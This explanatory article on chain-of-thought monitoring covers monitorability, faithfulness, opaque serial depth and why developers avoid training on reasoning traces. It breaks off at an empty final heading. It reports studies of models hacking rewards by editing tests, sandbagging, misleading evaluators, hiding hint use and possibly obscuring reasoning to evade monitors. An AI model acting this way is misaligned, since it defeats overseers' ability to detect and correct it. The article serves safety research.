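# Chain-of-thought monitoring as a tool for supervising highly capable AI, and the case against training on reasoning traces

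## What are a chain of thought and a chain-of-thought monitor?

Chain-of-thought monitoring is a way of supervising an AI system by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Many current language models write pages of reasoning on a hard problem, trying an approach, checking a figure, then dropping the approach and starting another. This text is called the chain of thought (CoT), or by some researchers the "reasoning trace". A monitor, usually a second language model, reads it and flags signs that the first model is cheating, deceiving its user or doing something nobody authorised.

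The method is already in everyday use. OpenAI runs monitors on all the work GPT-6 Astra does with software tools, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes it as typical for one advanced AI agent to review another's actions and reasoning.

### How a model comes to write its reasoning down

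A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a training algorithm adjusts these weights when the network makes mistakes. Given some text, the trained network only computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Each run is called a forward pass, and a 500-token reply takes 500 of them.

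The text a model has written so far therefore becomes part of its input, so the model can use it as scratch paper. Suppose a user asks for 17 × 24. A model that must reply with only the number has to compute 408 within the few forward passes that produce it. If it first writes a chain of thought, meaning intermediate steps such as 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, it then only has to add the two results.

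Researchers first got such lines by asking for them. In 2021 and 2022, several groups found that ordinary language models solved problems better when prompted to think out loud. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, see a drawback in this kind of reasoning. Developers had already trained those models to produce text that looks helpful and harmless, and that training also affects the reasoning, which may look helpful and harmless for the same reason the answer does.

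Reasoning models learn to write a chain of thought through reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and a grader, which may be a simple program or another model, gives each attempt a score, called the reward. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the text of high-scoring attempts more likely and the text of low-scoring attempts less likely. After training on many problems, the model writes long stretches of reasoning before it answers, because attempts with good reasoning scored better. OpenAI says this training teaches its models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The prose can be rough. One sample OpenAI published from its earlier model GPT-5.5 begins, "We need answer multiple choice."

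### What the reward depends on

Most of the argument over training on reasoning is about which parts of an attempt should affect the reward. In outcome-based training, the reward *R(x, a)* depends only on the problem *x* and the final answer or action *a*. Two attempts that reach the same correct answer earn the same reward, even if one contains muddled reasoning or a plan to deceive someone. Under direct supervision of reasoning, the reward *R(x, c, a)* also depends on the chain of thought *c*, so of two attempts with the same answer, the one with the more acceptable reasoning scores higher.

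Developers might want direct supervision for ordinary reasons. Korbak and colleagues, who use the common name "process supervision", mention training a model to keep its reasoning short, use valid steps, stick to a certain style or leave out offensive content. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes some of this as training chains of thought to "look nice".

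Outcome-based training also changes the reasoning, because it strengthens whatever reasoning tends to precede a good result. Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought in such training to a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output, because neither is graded and training shapes both only through their effect on the result. They argue that a chain of thought may therefore contain things that training would punish in an answer, such as an intention to misbehave. Researchers use the term optimisation pressure for the push that a reward exerts on some part of a model's behaviour, whether or not anyone intended it. Pure outcome-based training puts pressure on the reasoning to be useful, but no direct pressure on it to look innocent.

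It still leaves room for cheating on the result. A grader checks something measurable that stands in for what the developer wants, and a model can sometimes satisfy the grader without doing what the developer wants. Suppose a model has to repair a program that miscalculates shipping costs, and it gets a reward of 1 if all the automated tests pass and 0 otherwise. The model can earn the 1 by fixing the bug, or by opening the test file and changing the expected price to whatever the broken program returns. Changing the test is reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the test or reward instead of doing the task. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, recounts experiments that caught models doing this sort of thing. Since *R(x, a)* is the same for the repair and the trick, reinforcement learning will make the trick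 more likely next time. But the model may well have written in its chain of thought that it was going to change the test file before it did so.

### A monitor at work

A monitor receives a transcript of what the supervised model, often called the agent, has done so far, and a question about it. For the shipping program, the question might be whether the agent changed the tests to get them to pass. The monitor reads the transcript and returns a judgement.

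In laboratory tests, the experimenters already know the right judgement, so they can score the monitor. The questions OpenAI uses include whether a hint that the experimenters slipped into the task influenced the agent's answer, which steps the agent took to solve a problem with only a few valid solutions, and whether the result has a particular property, such as code that contains a reward hack. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of real cases that the monitor catches. The true negative rate, or specificity, is the share of innocent cases that it does not flag. OpenAI multiplies these rates to get a measure it calls g-mean². A monitor that flags everything has a recall of 1 but a specificity of 0, so its g-mean² is 0.

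Monitors in live use return more than a yes or no. When IT Brief Australia described OpenAI's monitor for the coding agents its staff use, it ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking. It read the agents' reasoning and tool use, reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes of completion, and gave suspicious ones a category and severity level. By the time of the GPT-6 Astra system card, alerts at the highest priority, P0, paged the company's security team. OpenAI now uses a language model reading transcripts as one part of a larger system. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists activation probes (small detectors that read the network's internal numbers), then a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation, and finally people.

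The response to a flag depends on when it arrives and how much effort it takes to handle. Korbak and colleagues name three responses: block the action, replace it with a safer one, or review it in more depth. The system can also discard the attempt and have the agent try again, which researchers call resampling. A monitor that raises many false alarms can still be useful if a second attempt takes almost no time or compute, but it would be useless if each alarm took up an hour of a security engineer's time. A review that arrives half an hour after the agent has finished is too late to block anything and can only start an investigation, so faster monitors would be worth having.

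Companies, outside organisations and governments all use AI monitors during training and testing as well as after release, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

### What the monitor gets to see

Researchers give monitors different information, and the results depend heavily on what they include. OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of monitor. A CoT-only monitor receives the agent's inputs and chain of thought. An action-only monitor receives the agent's inputs, answers, tool calls and tool outputs, but not its chain of thought. A full-context monitor receives all of this information, including the chain of thought, and OpenAI uses this kind to monitor Astra in practice.

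Actions alone are often enough to reveal misconduct, such as an agent deleting a company's database. Misconduct is harder to detect when it looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI's example is sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. A deliberately wrong answer looks the same as one given in ignorance, and only something like the model's reasoning could tell them apart.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compared the three scopes on models that pass text through the same layers several times before producing each token. It found action-only monitoring much weaker than the other two. Some tasks included a planted cue that pointed to a particular answer. The prompt asked for a brief explanation, but as the number of loops increased, several final answers from one model, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, became shorter and no longer explained how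 the cue related to the answer. The reasoning just before those answers still made the link explicit. These are hand-picked examples from a very small model, so they are more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for measuring it.

### Monitorability and faithfulness

A model's monitorability is how well a monitor can infer properties of the model's behaviour from what it is shown. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as monitorable to the extent that monitors can catch it doing something undesirable. Monitorability depends on both the model and the monitor, so a low score may result from the monitor's errors. When OpenAI investigated some of the differences in monitorability between two of its models, it traced them to a monitor misjudging innocent reasoning that looked suspicious.

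Faithfulness, which people often confuse with monitorability, is how closely the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Complete faithfulness is hard to achieve because a model can skip a step or give a false account of where an idea came from. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) found that some reasoning that tests count as unfaithful is merely incomplete. For monitoring, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) requires only that whenever a harmful action needs reasoning, the incriminating part appears in a form the monitor can read. A model planning to trick a user into handing over full control of a computer would have to write something to that effect, but it could leave out the rest of its reasoning.

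METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) gives a toy example in which a model receives a mathematics problem it cannot solve, along with a clue that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". In its reasoning, the model works on the problem for a while without success, then describes a dream in which it was supposed to multiply 8 by 2, adds 7 to 16, and answers 23. The dream is invented, so the reasoning misstates where the answer came from. But it still shows the arithmetic, which has nothing to do with the problem, so a reader can see that the model got its answer from somewhere else.

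METR then tested this on real models, treating use of the clue as a stand-in for misbehaviour. It chose problems that the models had failed ten times out of ten, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue. The monitor, OpenAI's o3, was given the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue or the prompt. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that did not. The models tested were from 2025, and a rather artificial prompt pushed them to use the clues. METR worried that this prompt might have made them mention the clues more than they otherwise would.

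Unfaithful reasoning can also make a monitor fail completely. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, the AI company Anthropic trained models on tasks whose rewards they could hack. The models learned the hacks and, in most of the tasks, almost never mentioned them in their chains of thought. Faithfulness doesn't guarantee monitorability either, because a chain of thought could record every step that mattered in a shorthand that no monitor could decode.

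### The two claims

Korbak and colleagues, 41 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, UK AISI and elsewhere, call readable reasoning a "unique opportunity" for AI safety. They argue that reading a model's reasoning may be one of very few ways to oversee systems more capable than their supervisors, since most other checks rely on somebody being able to recognise good work. Because this opportunity looks fragile, they also argue that developers should avoid putting strong training pressure on the reasoning itself. A model that loses reward for writing down a bad intention may learn to stop writing it down while keeping the intention.

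Even supporters of these two claims don't treat them as absolute. The Frontier Model Forum qualifies its advice against shaping the reasoning with "all else equal", and Korbak and colleagues accept that some form of direct supervision could be worth a small loss of monitorability if it made models behave much better. Both documents predate the models of late 2026. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than those of earlier models. Taylor and colleagues, who test new models for UK AISI, find that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

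## Why are there so few ways to supervise a model more capable than its overseers?

Losing some of this visibility would matter less if developers had plenty of other ways to oversee their models. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) suggests they will not, and describes chain-of-thought monitoring as possibly "one of few tools we will have to oversee superhuman models". Spelled out, the argument behind that phrase has four premises:

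1. Capable models will do work that their overseers cannot judge.
2. If training rewards a model for satisfying those overseers anyway, the model learns to look right, and its answers become poor evidence of what it was trying to do.
3. The other places to look (the model's actions, its activations and its own reports) either leave its intentions open or depend on methods that are not yet reliable.
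4. A chain of thought can show what a model is aiming at, even to a reader who could not have done the task, as long as training has not taught the model to hide it.

### Judging the answers

Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Overseers can sometimes check work they couldn't have done themselves. For example, a computer can check a formal proof that no mathematician could have found. But there is no such check for a research plan, a piece of legal advice, or everything a large program might do. OpenAI points out that a person can't realistically review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a superior programmer.

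People can judge more with help than alone. In experiments by Bowman and colleagues, participants who could chat with an unreliable language model did substantially better than either the model or unaided people. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists some of the more elaborate schemes that researchers have proposed. In debate, two models argue against each other in front of a weaker judge. In recursive reward modelling, models that have learned to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, which then help to train still stronger ones.

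*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimates how often weaker AI systems can successfully oversee stronger ones. The researchers had AI systems play games in which a weaker overseer faces a stronger opponent, and rated the systems' general ability in Elo points, the scale used in chess. They then estimated the success rate for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of the next. For a total gap of 400 points, which in chess gives the stronger player an expected score of about 91%, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game about hidden identities), 10.0% in a game about backdoors in code and 9.4% in a wargame. The rates fell further for wider gaps. These are games, and a real deployment would give the overseer more than one chance. Still,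 the estimated failure rate at the 400-point gap was above 85% in three of the four games, which casts doubt on the hope that clever arrangements of weaker judges will be enough.

### What a model learns from approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people approve of, or that a second model predicts they would. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when people can't check the answers properly. In one task, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice, and an evaluator had three minutes to decide whether to believe it. In another, the model wrote a program, and evaluators with programming experience had ten minutes to examine it and run their own tests.

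Training raised evaluators' approval by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two versions of the reading task, and by 14.3 points in programming, but correctness barely changed. Evaluators also judged the model's work less accurately. In one version of the reading task, their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The model had learned to make up supporting evidence or to pick out the parts of the passage that suited its answer.

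The programming result shows the mechanism most clearly. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. Although nobody had asked it to mislead anyone, the model learned to write partly wrong programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. The programs also became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

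These models were small by 2026 standards, with about seven billion weights each, and the evaluators lacked time rather than ability. With an hour, they might have caught most of the errors. But a judge who lacks ability probably relies on the same shortcuts as one who lacks time, such as trusting a confident tone. Once training has rewarded answers that exploit those shortcuts, a persuasive answer may come from a model that did the task, one that made a mistake, or one that set out to persuade, and overseers need other evidence to tell which.

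### Watching what the model does

Overseers can completely record a model's actions, which are what cause harm, but the record often doesn't show the reasons for them. In one test for sandbagging, a model learns that its developers will not deploy it if it scores above 50%. If it then scores 45%, the record looks the same whether it underperformed on purpose or did its best.

They could try to settle the matter by repeating the test without the threat. If the score jumps to 80%, the threat probably caused the earlier low score. This works only if they know what set off the behaviour and can remove it, which is reasonable to expect in a laboratory. In ordinary use, the model's reason to underperform might be in an email or project file that nobody thought to vary. Overseers who don't know how capable the model is may not notice that 45% is a low score.

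Reading a model's reasoning as well as its actions helps with this kind of ambiguity. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026) found that chain-of-thought monitors did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only actions. OpenAI expects the difference to grow as agents' actions become more complex, since a bug in 10,000 new lines of code is much easier to find if the agent wrote in its reasoning that it planned to insert one.

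### Reading the network's activations

Activations are harder for a model to hide because they are the computation itself, and they exist whether or not the model writes anything. The difficulty is that an overseer has to translate very large sets of numbers into a statement such as "this model believes its answer is false", and needs some way to check whether the translation is right.

One approach is to train a probe on examples in which researchers already know what the model was doing. Wen and colleagues tried a method that had scored 99.3%, on a measure where chance is 50%, with a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when it saw a certain trigger. The method did no better than chance on errors that their own model had learned to make convincing. A probe can learn to detect deception that researchers planted and still miss deception that arose by itself, which is the kind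 overseers most need to find.

Korbak and colleagues thought in 2025 that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, needed further breakthroughs before it could supply reliable tools for overseeing agents. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) that OpenAI had no promising backup plan for chain-of-thought monitoring and used no other white-box techniques, meaning methods that look inside the model. But the detection system OpenAI described in 2026 used at least one other such technique, activation probes. Their use doesn't show how much they would catch without the reasoning.

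### Asking the model to report on itself

A model that deceives its user could also deceive anyone who asks it about the deception. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty. After the model answers, it receives a request for a confession, in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions any doubts or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and receives more for admitting it.

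*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a numerical example to explain why confessions might work even when the grader is easy to fool. Suppose a coding problem is so hard that a real solution has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of getting past the grader. Training will favour the trick. If the confession's grader is just as easy to fool, a false denial also succeeds half the time. Admitting the trick is still the better policy if that grader accepts true admissions more than half the time. It probably will, because the model can point to exactly where it cheated, and checking an admitted fault is easier than searching for an unknown one.

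OpenAI tested confessions, in which a model reports whether it followed its instructions, using a grader that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of 12 and 18 words, and learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after them whatever their real length. As training went on, the grader judged the answers less accurately, but the confessions, which it also scored, became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures. Across a wider set of tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI put the average probability that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess at 4.4%. Most failures to confess came from confusion, such as the model not realising it had made a mistake. The method worked even when the model had written no chain of thought before its answer.

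OpenAI describes the method as a proof of concept, trained with relatively little computation. The arithmetic could also stop favoring confession if a more capable model became so persuasive that a false denial succeeded 95% of the time, because a true admission would then have to succeed even more often to be worth making. Confessions also have a fixed form. Barak and colleagues note that a model may honestly answer the questions it gets and still leave out something nobody knew to ask about, which a chain of thought might have contained. For example, in most of the cases counted as missed confessions in the test with the 50% limit, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say outright that it had done so to stay under the limit.

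Barak and colleagues got mixed results when they gave a monitor the model's confession instead of its chain of thought, or alongside it. In many cases the monitor did worse with confessions than with reasoning, though the tests were mostly about what had influenced an answer, which confessions are not designed to report. They regard the two as complementary.

### Leaving the reasoning alone

In his essay *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explains why the company is betting on the chain of thought. He starts from the fact that much of a reasoning model's ability comes from the reasoning it writes. He argues that if developers keep increasing training on the outcomes of that reasoning but never supervise the reasoning itself, training gives the model no direct reason to keep misaligned ideas or aims out of its chain of thought.

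In the shipping example, training would not penalize the model for announcing its plan to change the test file. Pachocki finds the idea "appealingly scalable". Unlike the other methods, it doesn't depend on overseers keeping up with the model, because nobody has to judge or even understand the reasoning during training. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users when it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to protect the reasoning from pressure to supervise it. A secondary aim was to stop others from training their own models on it.

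Not training on reasoning traces removes one motive for a model to hide its thinking, but it doesn't give the model a reason to write that thinking down. Models do so mainly because they need the text as working memory and because they picked up habits from human writing. Pachocki notes that misaligned tendencies that don't rely on the chain of thought need not show up in it, and that the method lets overseers monitor the increase in capability that comes from reasoning. A model that can flatter a user without thinking about it may leave no trace of doing so. If the same model needs several pages of planning to get a harmful change past a code review, it has to write the plan down, and the monitor has a chance to read it.

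That limit becomes more serious as models improve, and Pachocki says OpenAI's ability to rely on the method is "progressively diminishing". He gives three causes: reasoning now mixes with messages and tool use that developers do have to supervise, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they have become much smarter even without written reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI study he co-wrote two months later, also predicts that monitoring will get harder as models scale. Pachocki hopes to combine the chain of thought with activations by training monitors with direct access to the network's internals, and he counts confessions as an example.

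### When the reader cannot follow the reasoning

A model's overseers may be unable to follow its reasoning even if they can read all of it. It is not obvious what they would gain from reading a proof or a plan for a new drug that none of them understands.

Overseers can still gain something from reading a more capable model's reasoning, because recognising an aim takes less skill than checking the work. To check a step, a reader has to decide whether it follows from what came before, which may take as much skill as writing it. A bookkeeper who can't follow a tax lawyer's analysis will still understand a note in the margin about keeping the auditors away from it. OpenAI's 2025 work relied on this difference, using GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, to monitor a frontier reasoning model of the time. GPT-4o could understand what the agent meant by "Let's hack" without being the better programmer.

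A model's reasoning seems to get harder for weaker models to follow as the model writing it gets stronger. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models increasingly long opening portions of a stronger model's reasoning and checked at each point whether the small model could reach the right answer. They used 84,396 chains of thought from 12 models on mathematics, science and logic problems. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped the small ones slightly less (a correlation of −0.39), but the trend is loose. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model and ranked eleventh out of 12 for helpfulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness, so a strong model can apparently write reasoning that a weak one can use. The experiment didn't directly test whether a weak model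 can detect a strong one's aims, since none of the problems gave a model anything to conceal.

Checking the steps has a further weakness, even when the reader understands all of them. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems often came with invalid reasoning, and more often on harder problems. A monitor that flagged every invalid step would therefore flag much successful work.

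The distinction between steps and aims preserves much of the case for monitoring, but it sometimes fails, for example when judging a step takes rare expertise. Suppose a model designing an encryption system writes that it will use a certain constant because it makes the calculations faster. If the constant also makes the encryption breakable, and only a handful of specialists would know that, a reader has to judge the technical choice to suspect the motive. The model might well have written down the motive too, particularly if it had to search for a constant with that flaw, but it would have had less to write if it already knew one.

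Motivated reasoning is harder to deal with, because there may be no bad aim to find. Pachocki describes how a model that generally thinks "aligned" thoughts can, after enough training on very hard objectives, learn to distort those thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. He believes that recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model were probably an example. An agent might reason that its user wants a thorough security test, that a thorough test would include the neighbouring server, and that the user would surely have given permission if asked. Each sentence sounds considerate, but the inference is faulty, so a monitor has to judge the inference itself. It might do better by comparing many runs and noticing that the agent always resolves its doubts in favour of going ahead.

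The text might also drift into a shorthand that nobody can decode, although Korbak and colleagues thought in 2025 that models still wrote in a broadly human way. A more capable monitor could help with any of these kinds of difficult reasoning, but the overseers would then have to trust a second model that they can't check either.

### What the position paper claims

The phrase about superhuman models comes from OpenAI's March 2025 publication. Five of its six authors also signed the multi-laboratory position paper that Korbak and colleagues published later that year. The main text of that paper makes no claim about superintelligence. It presents monitoring as a way to catch some misbehaviour in AI agents and to get "a rare glimpse into how AI agents make decisions". It does not guarantee that the current degree of visibility will last, and warns that monitoring may stop working in more advanced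 models that understand their situation. Such a model might avoid thinking out loud when possible, and deliberately obscure its reasoning when it has to think out loud.

Korbak and colleagues also expect every oversight method to miss something, so they want several layers whose failures are unrelated. Two monitors that each miss 10% of cases will together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same cases. Confessions and activation probes are therefore worth developing even where they do worse than chain-of-thought monitoring, since they could still work when the written reasoning reveals nothing. The paper recommends investing in chain-of-thought monitoring only as an addition to other safety research.

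## Why would a model write down what it intends?

A model with no motive to hide an intention still needs a reason to write it down. Korbak and colleagues offer two. The first, necessity, is that some tasks are too long or intricate for a model to do without writing intermediate results in its chain of thought. The second, propensity, is that a model tends to write out its reasoning even on some tasks it could do without writing.

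Whether a model writes down its plans from necessity or propensity hardly matters when a monitor finds a plan to sabotage a program. It matters a great deal when the monitor finds nothing, because the model may have had a plan and not written it down. Overseers can rule that out if the sabotage is too complicated to plan without writing, but not if the model merely tends to write its plans down. In that case, Korbak and colleagues warn, a clean chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety. The tendency can also change, for instance if training penalises long reasoning and the model learns to skip steps. So a developer who wants to claim that a model could not have planned an attack unseen has to show that the model needed to write the plan down. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues could not tell how much of monitoring's success came from necessity rather than propensity.

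### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

The argument for necessity starts from the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each token enters at the bottom as a list of numbers, and each layer computes a new list for that token from the lists that the layer below produced for it and for the tokens before it. The top layer's list determines the probabilities for the next token. Information therefore moves up through the layers and from earlier tokens to later ones, and it can get back to a lower layer only if the model writes a token, which then enters at the bottom.

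Suppose a model works out in layer 80 that a password must be wrong. Layer 81 can use that conclusion, for this token or any later one, but layer 40 can't. If the model needs its lower layers to reason further from that conclusion, it has to write something down first.

This limits how many steps a model can take one after another, not how much it can compute at once. A machine that can do many additions simultaneously can add up 1,000 numbers in ten rounds, by adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. Other jobs are harder to divide up. One puzzle that Dhoot and Hao (2026) used in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* starts with the number 3. Three times in a row, the solver multiplies by 83, adds 15 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The results are 70, 5 and 42, and anyone following the instructions needs the 70 before they can get the 5.

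A model with 100 layers can take about 100 sequential steps in one forward pass. A longer prompt doesn't raise that number, because it adds parallel computation, not layers. But if the model writes 1,000 tokens, each pass can build on the last, allowing up to 100,000 sequential steps. A chain that long has to pass through a written token at least once every 100 steps. Real models will probably fall well short of the maximum, because a token chosen from 150,000 options carries only about 17 bits of information.

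### Counting the steps between words

Layers are a loose unit, since one design may do more computation per layer than another. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind counted simple operations instead. They treat a network as a circuit of gates, each of which performs one operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path through it.

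Their smallest example is a network with one input, two layers of four artificial neurons each, and one output. The first layer takes two steps to multiply the input by a weight and apply a simple function to the result. The second takes four steps to multiply, add four numbers in pairs (two of the steps), and apply the function. The output takes three steps to multiply and add four numbers, which brings the total depth to nine.

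Many different circuits can compute the same function *f*, so its depth is that of the shallowest one:

*Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of length(P))*

Here *C* ranges over circuits that compute *f* and aren't too large, meaning their size is at most polynomial in the number of the network's weights. Without that limit, a huge lookup table could make a long computation look shallow. The researchers then mark the points in the computation that people can read, such as the prompt and each written token. Each readable point *u* is a function *f_u* of the readable points before it. The model's opaque serial depth is the largest *Depth(f_u)*, which is the greatest number of steps it can take in sequence without passing through readable text.

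Nobody can search every possible circuit, but any circuit that performs the computation gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of Google models whose weights anyone can download. The bounds range from 4,490 steps for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. For the largest, the formula is 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps. A program they published does the calculation in a few seconds instead of several hours, but its results are about 28% higher.

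Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have since given a rough formula for an ordinary transformer. According to Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, the depth is about

*L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)*

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the length of each token's list of numbers, *S* is the number of tokens in the text, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. With 100 layers, lists of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives 100 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 8,600. Each of the 100 steps in the earlier example therefore stands for 86 smaller ones. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight reasoning model with a depth above 17,000. A model that fed its activations back into itself in place of words could go through pass after pass without reaching a readable point, and the argument from necessity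 would not apply to it.

A model with a low depth has to write often, but people may not be able to understand what it writes. Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if the model first learned to produce it from human-made material, and if developers have not since added outputs with no human-derived meaning or altered the model to treat its tokens as another kind of data. A chain of thought that turns to gibberish during training still counts as readable under this rule. They chose the rule so that a developer can calculate a model's depth before training it.

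Researchers also can't tell from the figure which plans fit within it. Under widely believed assumptions, shallow circuits cannot solve some planning problems, but that theory describes what happens as problems grow without limit. So researchers have to test models to find out whether hiding a backdoor in a particular program takes 5,000 steps or 50,000.

### The externalized reasoning property

Korbak and colleagues claim that when a task is hard enough, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can understand what it writes there unless something interferes. They call this the "externalized reasoning property". The need for working memory follows from the architecture. People can understand the text because models learn to predict huge amounts of human writing before any reinforcement learning, so they tend to use words the way people do. Later training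 can weaken that tendency.

Even if the property holds, monitoring could fail in two ways. The text might not mean what it seems to mean, or the incriminating part of the reasoning might never appear in it.

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both gaps with a person trying to solve a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person forgets everything they have done, and in each interval they can read the board and add one word. They would write whatever helped them carry on, such as a partial result, an abbreviation or a private code, and do some of the work in their head. A visitor who read the board as ordinary prose could easily misunderstand it.

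Levy and colleagues give the example of a program that produces the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, computing each number from the ones before it. Another program could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and subtract ten whenever it read a number back. A third could write only every other number and recompute the missing ones. They conclude that researchers should decode reasoning tokens as the state of a computation instead of reading them as English. The example proves that a private code is possible, but it doesn't make one likely in a model that learned its language from people and for which ordinary English already works.

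The possibility that a model leaves some of its reasoning unwritten is harder to dismiss. Suppose an agent is moving a company's records to a new server. It may need pages of notes to keep track of 4,000 files. But when it reaches the log that records its own earlier mistakes, it may not need to write anything to decide to leave that file behind. The notes would then be necessary and accurate, but contain nothing suspicious. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about experiments, noting that proving a model needs its chain of thought does not prove that all the relevant computation appears there.

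The agent would have more to write if it also had to change the file count, adjust a report and prepare an explanation for the administrator. Korbak and colleagues therefore expect the need to reason in writing to help monitors most with harms that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer. They leave open whether all the worst harms need that much reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI with tasks where one bad action is enough to cause severe harm.

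### Hints that models used but did not mention

In April 2025, Anthropic published what became the standard evidence against trusting a chain of thought. Its researchers gave multiple-choice questions to two early reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, with and without a hint about the answer. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Another was fake metadata containing the answer. In a third, the researchers told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, gave it the answer, and let it decide whether to use that answer. When a hint had influenced the model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

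Claude mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and R1 did so 39% of the time. For the class of hints that included the one about unauthorised access, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. Chains of thought that omitted the hints were longer on average, so the models weren't leaving them out to save space. Further outcome-based training on hard mathematics and programming problems made Claude mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Anthropic illustrates the worst cases with a medical question about which of four things increases the risk of cancer. A hint points to fish, and the model writes a long argument for fish without mentioning the hint.

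The exact rates are less certain than the pattern. Chua and Evans (2025) ran a similar test in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* and found that R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, against 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Redwood Research repeated Anthropic's study on 30 models in 2026 and could not reproduce its figures for R1. The choice of judge model may explain part of the difference, because Claude 3 Opus counted far fewer admissions than the newer Claude Opus 4.8 in the same transcripts.

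All 30 models still followed hints some of the time, and all of them were more open about it when the hint was wrong. Part of that difference comes from the study's design, because the researchers only counted correct hints on questions that a model had first got wrong. When they asked again without a hint, the model got about 41% of those questions right at least once, so some models that seemed to conceal a correct hint had probably just solved the problem. Excluding the questions that a model got right without a hint cut the median difference from 34 percentage points to 19. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints comparatively often and rarely mentioned them, but the researchers could only see summaries of their reasoning.

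*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also give unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions, where nobody has planted a hint. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and justifies it with different reasoning each time. Reasoning models did this less than others, but still did it.

### Easy hints and hard ones

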